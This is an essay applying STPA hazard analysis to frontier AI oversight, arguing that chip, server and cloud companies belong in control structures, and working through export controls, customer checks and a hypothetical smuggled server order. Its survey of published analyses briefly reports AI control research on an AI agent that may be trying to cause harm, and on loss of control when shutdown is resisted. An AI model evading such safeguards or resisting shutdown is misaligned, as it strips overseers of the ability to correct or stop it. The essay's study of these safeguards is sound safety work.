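# Chipmakers and Cloud Providers as Controllers in Models of Frontier AI Oversight

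## Control structures and the AI chip supply chain

Frontier AI oversight means keeping the most capable AI systems within safe limits. AI companies, governments and outside evaluators share this work. Safety engineers study such arrangements by drawing a control structure, a diagram that shows who can act on what and what information comes back. Published diagrams for AI usually stop at the company that trains the model, or at that company and its regulator, and treat computing power as a given.

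That company gets its computing power through a chain of other firms. The power comes from AI chips, the data-centre processors that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The compute companies are the firms that make, sell or rent out these chips. Each can refuse a customer, and each sees some of what its customers do. To decide whether they belong in the diagram, an analyst needs to know how a control structure works and how a chip gets from the factory to a training run, the long computation that produces a model.

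### The control loop

The usual method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and the standard guide is the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Older methods of hazard analysis look for parts that can break, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part does its job. In the well-known case of the Mars Polar Lander, the fault lay in how the sensors and the software worked together. As the spacecraft came down, its legs unfolded and shook, the footpad sensors registered the shaking as a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) points out in *STPA Introduction* that the sensors and the software had both met their specifications.

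A driver on a motorway illustrates the vocabulary of control structures. The driver is a *controller*: a person, organisation or program responsible for keeping a process, here the car's motion, within safe limits and able to act on it. Pressing the brake is a *control action*, and the pedal, hydraulic lines and brake pads are the *actuator*, the means of carrying it out. *Feedback* is information about the state of the process that reaches the controller, such as the speedometer reading and the view through the windscreen. The driver uses it to form a *process model*, a set of beliefs about the car's speed, the road surface and the gap to the car in front. The driver acts on those beliefs, so if they are wrong or out of date, the driver can do the wrong thing even when the car is working properly.

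STPA works back from losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as an injury. A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. Driving too close to another vehicle is a hazard, though it may do no harm for years until the car in front stops suddenly. The *system boundary* separates what the analysis treats as controllable from what it treats as environment. The driver and the car are inside it, while ice and other people's driving are outside.

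An *unsafe control action* is a control action that causes a hazard, and there are four ways in which it can do so.

| How the action is unsafe | The driver's brake |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Traffic ahead stops and the driver does not brake |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The driver brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The driver brakes two seconds after the brake lights ahead come on |
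| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The driver brakes in time, then lifts off before the car has slowed enough |

Every entry includes the circumstances because they determine whether braking is safe. Leveson and Thomas insist on this, arguing that engineers would never have put an action in the design if it were always unsafe. They also hold that the four types are provably complete. For example, braking with too little force counts as giving the wrong action, so it doesn't need a separate row.

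A *loss scenario* explains why an unsafe control action occurs, or why a correct one has no effect. For example, a driver might brake late because a fogged windscreen hid the lights ahead, or brake at the right moment but fail to slow down because the brake line had leaked. An investigation that looked only at the driver's decisions would miss the leak.

The analysis as a whole has four steps:

1. Define its purpose: the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them, and the system boundary.
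2. Model the control structure, with its controllers, control actions and feedback.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Identify the loss scenarios.

STPA is a worst-case method and does not estimate probabilities. Analysts list an unsafe control action even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may also fail. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older techniques found and many more. They wrote the method's handbook and have an interest in the result, but the claim is plausible for systems made up largely of software and organisations, where few accidents begin with a broken part.

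### What counts as control

Thomas gives four conditions for being a controller, which go back to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the system, be able to find out what that state is, and have a model of the system. Being able to affect a process is therefore not enough to make someone a controller. A driver asleep at the wheel, for example, can still press the brake pedal but doesn't meet the other three conditions.

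Leveson and Thomas add that control involves purposeful decisions, and usually authority and supervision as well. In their example, a pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from air traffic control but gains no authority over air traffic control. The declaration is feedback, despite its large effect. In a control structure diagram, authority runs down the page and feedback runs up.

A downward arrow in a control structure means only that one party can send instructions to another. Later steps of the analysis examine whether the other party receives, understands and follows them. Similarly, an upward arrow means only that a reporting channel formally exists, and the reports it carries may be late or false.

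### Where to draw the boundary

Leveson and Thomas's rule of thumb is that the most useful system boundary includes "the parts of the system over which the system designers have some control". In their example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers cannot change the wind and may have no say over the city, but they can do something about the release, so the release is the hazard to analyse.

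"Some control" is a low standard, and people can reasonably disagree about what meets it. The analyst decides where to draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and Eclipse's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide for software projects, describes the boundary as an arbitrary construct that need not match any physical division. The boundary can still affect the analysis, because the analyst looks for unsafe control actions only among the controllers inside it.

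In a small Dutch study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined a program that helps municipal caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They first mapped its oversight, mainly from the city's public register of algorithms, and then asked six people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations to correct the map. The civil society staff added complaint routes that the register left out, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. Municipal staff added the political bodies that had commissioned the program. The researchers could then describe failures that the register alone would not have revealed. In one, officials settle complaints case by case and nobody looks for a pattern, so the developer never hears that the program has a systematic error.

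The exercise involved six people and one program, so it cannot show how often a wider map is useful. De Troya and colleagues conclude from it that deciding what belongs on such a map is partly a political matter. Each participant knew a different part of the system and thought different things were missing.

### From lithography machines to frontier models

The AI chip supply chain has six main stages. This outline omits a good deal, such as memory chips and electricity, but it covers the firms whose decisions most affect who gets computing power.

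The chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength allows finer patterns. Only ASML sells machines that use it, which makes this the most concentrated stage of the chain.

TSMC, in Taiwan, is a foundry, meaning it uses the machines to make chips that other companies design. Its share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the TrendForce estimate reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The figure covers all kinds of chips, including those for phones and cars, so it is only a rough guide to TSMC's position in AI chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) lists tight supply of the advanced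 processes used for AI processors among the causes of that quarter's record foundry revenue. Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC at the leading edge, and both brought chips of the new 2-nanometre generation to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

Nvidia, an American company, designs AI chips, has TSMC make them, and sells them. To compare it with other designers, analysts convert all chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the AI research institute Epoch AI, lists Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s by this method. The measure is based on specifications, so performance in real use can differ.

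Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came next with 976,000, followed by AMD (226,000), Amazon (221,000) and Huawei (132,000). Nvidia is more dominant among suppliers to buyers who want to own chips, because Google and Amazon designed theirs mainly for their own data centres. Excluding those two, Nvidia's share is about 89%. Nvidia's lead among these buyers may narrow, since Google has begun to sell its chips to outside customers.

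Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn build Nvidia's chips into complete systems, and resellers deliver them to data centres. More companies operate at this stage than at earlier ones, but the best available measure of it is indirect. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI treats these customers as the largest cloud and internet companies. The other half came from many smaller buyers, and Nvidia's own records do not always show who they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler. Weeks or months may pass before the chips run in a data centre.

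Cloud companies rent out computing power from their data centres, and the largest of them are known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Unlike the other four, Meta has no cloud business. In the rental market, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research data in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), though that spending includes ordinary computing such as websites and databases. Cloud companies also don't always own the computing power they rent out. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers.

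At the end of the chain are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates of how much computing power five of them used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
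| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Even so, Epoch AI notes that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other users. But the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google designs chips, rents them out and trains frontier models on them, so it operates at three stages of the supply chain. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors.

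A control structure is a functional model whose arrows represent instructions and information. A list of supply chain stages shows only the path of the goods, and a chip can pass from one firm to the next without either controlling anything the other does with it.

### Counting computing power: FLOP and TPP

Rules about AI hardware use two measures that are easy to confuse. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second.

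An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and large training runs reach only part of that peak. At an assumed 40% of peak, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. If OpenAI could have used all the computing power in the table above for this run, it would have finished in less than two days.

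Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip speed in US export rules. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For one H100:

1,978 trillion 8-bit operations per second → 1,978 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable. An H100 performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so 989 × 16 gives the same result as the 8-bit calculation. Epoch AI observes that peak speed usually halves when bit length doubles, so the choice of format seldom affects the result. In October 2023 the US government set its main threshold for AI chips at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

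TPP measures the rated performance of a single chip, while FLOP counts the total computation in a completed job. To calculate FLOP from TPP, an official would have to know how many chips a customer has, how long they ran and how close to full capacity. An export licence for a batch of chips doesn't establish any of these.

### BIS and the reach of US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export rules. It decides which goods, software and technology need a licence, depending on the country, buyer and use. It also grants or refuses licences and keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not send controlled items to without one. It can fine companies that break the rules, and it works with the Justice Department on criminal cases. BIS has traditionally regulated the movement of goods and technology,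 but a rule of 19 November 2026 concerns remote access to advanced chips.

BIS rules can apply to ASML and TSMC even though neither company is American and most of what they sell never passes through the United States. This is because US law attaches to the product as well as to the seller. An American-made item stays under the rules when its owner ships it from one foreign country to another. A foreign-made item falls under them if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25%. The broadest provision, the foreign direct product rule, covers items made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology or software, when the items are going to a destination or customer that the rule specifies.

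This provision can apply to much of advanced chipmaking. TSMC's factories depend on equipment from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and chip designers depend on American design software. ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from its subsidiary in San Diego.

American officials have no authority to enter a factory in the Netherlands or Taiwan, but BIS can cut off supplies the factory cannot easily replace, such as tools, spare parts and software updates, by putting the company on the Entity List. In STPA terms, BIS is a controller, and refusing a licence is one of its control actions. The actuator is the exporter, whose staff have to stop the shipment. BIS also gets much of its information about a sale from the exporter, through licence applications and shipping records.

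## What changes in the model when compute companies become controllers

The exporter's staff who carry out BIS's licence refusals also make decisions that never reach BIS, such as whether to believe what a new customer says about itself. For those decisions, the exporter may be a controller as well as an actuator. The exporter rarely appears in either role in published hazard analyses of frontier AI, because most place the system boundary at the AI developer.

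### How published models draw the boundary

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied one case, in which an AI agent carries out research tasks inside an AI company and nobody knows whether it can be trusted. The agent's safeguards come from AI control, a field that seeks to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. Mylius drew the boundary of the analysis around the company, with thirteen elements inside it, including people, teams and programs, and the internet outside. Mylius identified organisational as well as technical causes of failure. In one scenario, security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist.

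All six losses in the analysis, from stolen intellectual property to fines, fall on the company itself. Mylius notes that a full analysis could add losses to others, such as damage to national security, and that including regulators and compute providers would help in preparing for a serious incident. The narrower analysis ends when the code leaves the company. Whoever receives the code may need many AI chips to use it, but the diagram omits the firms that could refuse to supply those chips.

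In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks, company risk reports and laws to model a generic developer whose AI agent writes code for the developer's own systems. Their fullest control structure has 15 controllers, all inside the developer: five AI programs, four pieces of security infrastructure and six human roles. The regulator receives incident reports but has no control action. In another part of the analysis, they treat computing power as a background function that the developer's platform engineers provide, and they assume it is stable over a single coding task. That assumption is fair for their purpose, but it means their analysis cannot produce a failure in which someone supplies computing power to the wrong user.

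In the public record, Carlucci and colleagues found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out, including pausing or restricting an AI model. They acknowledge that developers may have such people and not have disclosed them. An analyst whose oversight model includes only the developer can look for the missing authority only among the developer's staff. A wider oversight model would also include the cloud company that rents servers to the developer, which can also stop an AI model from running.

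Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts using the same sources would probably draw different structures and find different hazards. They defend their narrow boundary by arguing that harm to society at large belongs to a higher-level system, and that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to yield usable requirements. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) limited their scope further, to one simple control loop in operation. They list systems with no single controller among the cases they have not fully addressed, and the AI chip supply chain is such a system.

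At the other extreme, *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* applies STPA to the whole political economy of AI. It counts fourteen kinds of controller, among them governments, investors, AI developers, labour ministries and "compute infrastructure providers". That last group covers chip designers, foundries, the largest cloud companies and energy firms. The author derives 65 unsafe control actions and nine loss scenarios from 26 control actions. The analysis is a chapter of an online book whose *About This Book* page describes the book as a personal research project and identifies the author only by the account name ccabos.

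Adding chip companies to the model doesn't guarantee that an analyst will find the hazards of the chip trade. The nine scenarios concern matters such as jobs, market concentration, the quality of public information and the risk of war over chip supplies. None involves chip smuggling or an unmonitored training run. This is because the analyst chooses the losses in the first step of STPA, and this analysis began with questions about employment, economic power and geopolitics. The list of actors also leaves out server makers and resellers, so the model can't represent a sale that goes wrong between them.

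### A test for calling a company a controller

Thomas's four conditions for control (a goal, a means of acting, a way of observing and a model) are widely shared in safety engineering. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the same four. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing on safety management, give nearly the same list but replace the goal with a "preference function", a ranking of outcomes from better to worse.

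A company's goal is hard to establish. Its sales staff and its compliance lawyers may want different things, and outsiders cannot inspect their motives. Responsibility is easier to check, because it leaves a trace in a law, a licence condition, a contract or a published policy. Replacing the goal with an assigned responsibility gives a test that suits organisations:

1. Responsibility: someone has given the company the job of keeping a particular process within safe limits.
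2. Means of acting: the company can change the state of that process.
3. Feedback: information about the process reaches the company.
4. Process model: the company forms beliefs about the process from that information and uses them in its decisions.

The analyst has to apply the test to one process at a time. A foundry might pass it for producing advanced chips but fail it for the training runs that later use those chips, because the foundry can't observe or stop those runs.

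Wahlström and Rollenhagen present their conditions as requirements for successful control. If an analyst left out every company that failed any of them, the diagram would show only working controllers, and the analysis would miss the blind spots. It is better to include companies that have responsibility and the means to act, and to record missing feedback or a poor process model as a finding. By this rule, a driver asleep at the wheel is still in the diagram, as a controller who is getting no feedback.

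Some companies are able to stop a training run but have no responsibility for overseeing it. An electricity supplier, for example, could end a run by disconnecting the data centre, but supplying the power does not make it answerable for what the data centre computes. An analyst can mark such a company as a possible controller, and lawmakers can then decide whether to give it that responsibility.

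### Export compliance, customer checks and allocation

People who want compute companies to take on a safety role usually have three powers in mind: complying with export law, checking customers, and deciding who gets scarce hardware. Each is one part of a control loop.

In export compliance, BIS constrains the company through licence requirements, and the company turns these into a decision rule for its staff, such as holding any order whose buyer is on the Entity List. STPA calls such decision logic a *control algorithm*. The rule gives the company the responsibility that the test requires, but no information about the customer. A compliance department can follow the rule perfectly and still approve a smuggler's order if the papers name a permitted buyer in a permitted country.

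A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. It acts mainly as a sensor, though it may also deter some dishonest buyers. The company's actuator is its ability to refuse the order. If the sales department accepts the order whatever the check finds, the check gives the company information but no control over who gets the product.

KYC checks also have the usual weaknesses of sensors. Leveson points out that sensors may take readings only at intervals, and that the resulting delays limit how well a controller can respond to a disturbance. A check made when a customer opens an account is a single reading, so it won't detect if the customer later changes owners or resells what it bought. The check also examines the customer's documents, which may be a poor guide to where the hardware goes.

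Allocation is an actuator because a supplier with more orders than stock decides which customers get chips or server time, how much they get and when. This gives the supplier finer control than refusing a sale. It can, for instance, deliver 200 servers now and the rest after its staff have visited the site. The effect depends on scarcity, since a customer who can buy the same hardware elsewhere loses little. A supplier can also use allocation equally well for purposes unrelated to safety, such as rewarding its largest customers. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, for example, treats long-term capacity contracts as a cause of market concentration.

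A complete loop needs all four parts. Export law sets the limit, and a know-your-customer (KYC) check gives the company information about the customer. The company then applies the compliance rule to that information to reach a decision, which it carries out by refusing or allocating compute.

### An order for 2,000 servers

A hypothetical case shows how the choice of boundary affects an analysis. A server maker receives an order for 2,000 AI servers from a reseller in a country where the sale needs no licence. The reseller says the servers are for a new local cloud company, but an AI developer in another country is paying for them, and export law bars that developer from having them. At eight chips per server, the order contains 16,000 AI chips. If they are H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about six months.

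In the first model, the controllers are a frontier developer's safety staff and the regulator that developer reports to. None of them sells servers or hears about the order, and the buyer is a different company that reports to neither. An analyst could note that an unknown developer might obtain 16,000 chips, but only as a fact about the environment, like the wind direction in Leveson and Thomas's nuclear example. Because the model contains no control action over the order, the third step of STPA produces nothing about it.

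The wider model includes BIS, the chip designer, the server maker and the reseller. Leveson and Thomas give a template for the next part. A hazard names the system, an unsafe condition and the losses it can lead to, and a safety constraint reverses the condition or states what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For this order:

- Loss L-1: An advanced AI system causes deaths or damages national security.
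- Hazard H-1: The supply chain puts AI chips in the hands of a party that export law bars from having them [L-1].
- Safety constraint SC-1: The supply chain must keep AI chips out of the hands of parties that export law bars from having them [H-1].
- Safety constraint SC-2: If such a party does obtain AI chips, the companies and authorities in the supply chain must detect this and limit the harm [H-1].

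The hazard does not mention resellers or false papers because those are causes, which Leveson and Thomas leave to later steps so that analysts don't settle on the obvious ones too early. Similarly, the constraints do not mention KYC checks or tracking devices, because naming a solution at this stage can keep analysts from seeing a better one. SC-2 already reveals a weakness, since after delivery the server maker can no longer refuse the order and may have no way of knowing where the servers are.

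The server maker's main control action is to hold the order until it has established who will use the servers. This action can be unsafe in all four ways.

| How the action is unsafe | The server maker's hold |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The reseller cannot show who will run the servers, and the server maker ships them anyway |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The server maker holds the order and tells the reseller exactly which document looked false, while other suppliers know nothing, so the buyer corrects the document and orders elsewhere |
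| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The server maker orders the hold after the servers have left the country |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The server maker lifts the hold on receiving a signed statement of use, before anyone has confirmed that the data centre exists |

The table omits holding an honest customer's order for months because that action does not lead to H-1. It would belong there if the analyst had also counted lawful customers' loss of computing power among the losses.

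The last step looks for loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues describe a set of four questions for this, devised by Thomas, which work round the control loop. They ask about bad decisions, bad feedback, actions that nobody carries out, and processes that do not respond. Each one yields a scenario for the order:

- The feedback is correct and the decision is wrong. A compliance officer sees that the reseller is two months old, but a sales manager overrules her to meet a quarterly target.
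- The feedback is wrong. The server maker's only source of information about the final customer is the reseller, who gets paid only if the servers ship.
- The decision is right and nobody carries it out. Head office orders a hold, but a regional warehouse fills the order from stock.
- The company carries out the decision and the process does not respond. The server maker refuses the order, and the buyer gets the same chips from a competitor.

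The server maker's compliance department can do something about the bad decision, the bad feedback and the warehouse, but no single company can deal with the competitor.

### Can a company that seeks profit be a safety controller?

Some critics will think it naive to call a server maker a safety controller, because its business is selling servers and its managers' bonuses may depend on a large order.

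System safety does not assume good motives. Leveson gives the example of drug companies, whose pursuit of profit is legitimate but will not necessarily produce the safe and effective medicines that society wants. Similarly, Leveson and Thomas note that if each airline flew whenever and wherever suited it, too many aircraft would arrive at busy airports at once, so air traffic control constrains them all. They define control broadly to include regulation, insurance, the courts and self-interest, and say incentives can partly control how people behave. A company's refusal to deal with a smuggler therefore works just as well if it is motivated by fear of a fine as it would with a better motive.

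In Mylius's analysis, a safety team detects a dangerous event but delays the shutdown because of commercial pressure to finish a project. Mylius records the conflict of goals as a cause of the unsafe control action and keeps the team in the diagram, where the analyst can look for a remedy. The analyst should treat the sales manager who overrules a compliance officer the same way. The remedy might be to give the officer's decision legal force, or to stop paying sales staff for orders still under review.

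The critics' argument is much stronger where the responsibility is voluntary. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* observes that AI developers are bound by their safety frameworks only by choice and can amend them. A chip company's voluntary customer policy would have the same weakness. The company could meet the responsibility part of the test this year and drop the policy next year, when sales are slow. Leveson, in a passage quoted in an online essay also called *Engineering a Safer World*, requires only that society distribute responsibility for safety appropriately among its parts, and she recognises that some companies will be unwilling or unable to carry their share. Compute companies can therefore be controllers, but a sound model also needs a controller above them with its own feedback about whether they are doing the job.

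### What "visible only then" means

Policy researchers described hazards such as chip smuggling and unmonitored training runs without drawing a control structure. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explained how cloud companies could detect a customer's large training run and check whether the customer had reported it as required. They worked this out by considering who has which information, without using STPA. Their work counts against a claim that advocates of a wider model can make, that these hazards become visible only when the model includes compute companies. The server order seems to support that claim, since the narrow model was no help there.

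So the claim holds only in the diagram, because the real people working on the problem could see the hazard clearly.

STPA might still add thoroughness. A researcher who already worries about smuggling will think of the seller who fails to check, but is less likely to think of the seller who checks, refuses and thereby teaches the smuggler how to pass the next check. That entry came from asking how placing a hold could be dangerous, which STPA requires analysts to ask about every control action.

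Some evidence for this benefit comes from outside the chip trade. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found several defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgment is retrospective, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, was one of the study's two authors. Google's software is also a system that one company owns and can inspect, unlike a supply chain spread over several countries.

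The evidence is thinner for compute companies. The chapter on the political economy of AI included chip designers and foundries in its model but identified neither hazard. A fairer test would have two teams of analysts study the same supply chain, one using STPA and the other its usual methods, and compare the hazards they list. Mylius proposes a similar pilot for AI companies, which would compare STPA's results with the risks a company has already identified and track the cost. Until someone runs such a trial on the chip supply chain, the defensible claim is that the wider model lets an analyst assign a known hazard to the companies that could act on it and work out what information each would need.

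### Regulatory intermediaries

The closest concept in policy research to a compute company as controller is the *regulatory intermediary*, a private organisation that helps a regulator apply its rules to someone else. For example, governments require airlines to keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, because airlines, unlike governments, deal with every passenger. Banks do similar work against money laundering. Heim and colleagues argue that companies providing computing power should play this role for frontier AI.

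They give two reasons why this would be efficient. First, one provider usually serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few companies. There are far fewer providers that can support frontier AI than there are banks. Second, providers can screen customers by how much computing power they use, which leaves small users alone. Providers already have some duties of this kind, such as detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material.

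Heim and colleagues describe four capacities that a provider could offer. The right-hand column translates them into the terms of a control structure.

| Capacity | What the provider does | Place in a control structure |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects models and data from theft | A separate loop, in which the process is access to the model |
| Record keeping | Stores information about customers and their use of computing power | Stored feedback |
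| Verification | Checks who customers are and some of what they run | Sensor |
| Enforcement | Restricts or ends a customer's access | Actuator |

They treat reporting to the government separately. In many cases, they suggest, a provider should hand over its records only when the law requires it, for instance under a warrant, while very large training runs might justify automatic reports. Disclosing records only on request protects customers' privacy, but the regulator must then suspect something before it can ask. A training run that nobody suspects therefore stays out of the regulator's process model.

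Research on intermediaries covers whether a company is well placed to help and whether the burden on it is fair. STPA adds the question of how the company could fail in the role, through a late decision or a false belief. Heim and colleagues also focus their proposal on the companies that run data centres. They present it as more precise than export controls on chips, because a provider can adjust or withdraw access at any time. That advantage applies only to hardware that a cooperative provider still operates. If the 2,000 servers reach the hidden buyer's own data centre, no independent cloud company controls the buyer's access to the chips.

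A similar difficulty arises when a provider and an AI developer belong to the same company, as with Google. Heim and colleagues insist that such a company should not escape the rules by calling its use of compute internal. Even if the rules applied, the sensor and the process it measures would have the same owner, so a regulator would need an independent way to check the readings.

### When each controller assumes that another one checks

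Adding controllers to a system can make it less safe if each relies on the others. In the server case, the chip designer may assume that the server maker knows its customers. The server maker may assume that the reseller has checked the final user. The reseller may assume that BIS would have put a dangerous buyer on the Entity List, and BIS may assume that exporters will report anything odd. Each assumption is reasonable, but the order goes through without anyone checking the buyer. In STPA terms, each company fails to provide a control action because its process model wrongly includes a check by someone else.

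The diagram would show three controllers whether or not their checks are independent, but the protection they provide can differ greatly. Suppose three companies each examine an order and each misses one false buyer in ten. If the checks are independent, all three miss the same buyer in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or one in a thousand. If all three rely on the same forged statement from the reseller, they succeed or fail together, and the figure stays at one in ten.

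Carlucci and colleagues used STECA, a companion method to STPA that examines coordination between controllers separately. They found that AI developers' published documents contain detailed accounts of monitoring and access controls, but much less about coordination and who keeps the underlying policies up to date. Supply chain rules can have the same fault. For example, a contract clause stating that "customers will be screened" doesn't specify who does the screening, so each party can assume it is the other's job.

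Carlucci and colleagues also describe how several safeguards can weaken together. Inside a developer, busy staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that seldom catch anything and review more code in the same time. Each change is sensible on its own, but all of them respond to the same pressure and each weakens a safeguard, so a problem that gets past one becomes more likely to get past the rest. They inferred this pattern from public documents and have not confirmed it in practice. In the chip trade, demand for AI hardware is an obvious common pressure because it gives every seller a reason to process orders faster.

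The usual remedy is to assign each check to a named company and make the others wait for its result. For the server order, the server maker could use company registers, instead of the reseller's word, to establish who owns the final customer. The chip designer could confirm that the data centre exists and has enough electricity for 2,000 servers. Nothing would ship until each company had received the other's result.

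A buyer who is refused can still go to a competitor. To prevent this, sellers would have to know about each other's refusals, but rivals have good commercial reasons not to share customers' names. A government agency such as BIS could collect the refusals and warn other sellers without revealing who had turned the buyer away. The agency would then control the market as a whole, which no seller can do alone.

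## ASML and TSMC: who can make advanced chips

Unlike server makers, ASML and TSMC have few or no competitors for their most advanced products, so a refusal by either company can determine what a customer is able to build. But both are several sales away from any AI model, and they know much less about what happens to their products than a cloud company knows about what happens to its own.

### What ASML can withhold

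Chinese foundries have none of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. They make their most advanced chips with an older type of ASML machine, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which uses light of a longer wavelength and sharpens the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A foundry can still make quite advanced chips with these machines by printing one layer in several passes, though each pass takes time and ruins some of the chips. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has used this method to make 7-nanometre chips, which are advanced enough for AI processors.

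ASML can refuse to sell either type of machine. After a sale, it can also withhold the spare parts, software updates and skilled engineers that the machines need for as long as they run. It may also be able to disable EUV machines remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could do this to TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan.

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. It has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 it began requiring licences for the more capable immersion machines, and in September 2024 it extended the requirement to two older immersion models. Parts and software updates for these machines also need a licence.

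American law also restricts ASML. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, which limits whom ASML can send to repair machines there. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended US controls to more equipment from foreign factories, but exempted exports from countries such as the Netherlands that had comparable controls. In January 2025 BIS added controls on parts, software and technology that help a DUV machine print finer features or align a chip's layers more precisely.

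The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press the Netherlands to go further. It would make allies tighten their controls on China or face American restrictions on their equipment, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The bill mainly targets the sale and servicing of immersion machines. Allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), and the bill would cover support for machines ASML has already delivered.

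| What ASML can withhold from a Chinese factory | Limits in late November 2026 | When the factory's output suffers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML exports none to China | When the factory tries to move to finer patterns |
| Immersion DUV machines | The more capable models need a Dutch licence, and ASML still sells less advanced ones | When the factory tries to expand |
| Parts and software updates | Those for restricted machines need a Dutch licence, and US rules cover certain upgrades | When stocks run out or a machine loses precision |
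| Engineers' visits | Americans may not support advanced production, and the MATCH Act would restrict servicing more widely | When a fault is beyond the factory's own technicians |

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach into other countries. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country is responsible for its own security policy and export controls, according to *荷兰外交部：荷兰对美国限制阿斯麦对华出口计划表示担忧* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Money is also at stake, since China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that on 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all if the bill became law. He planned to ask Washington not to enforce such a law, and to consider countermeasures with the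 European Union.

In a control structure, ASML would then have two controllers giving it conflicting instructions. It could hold a Dutch licence to service a machine that the US bans it from servicing. An analyst who drew only BIS above ASML would miss this conflict.

### How soon a refusal affects output, and what ASML can see

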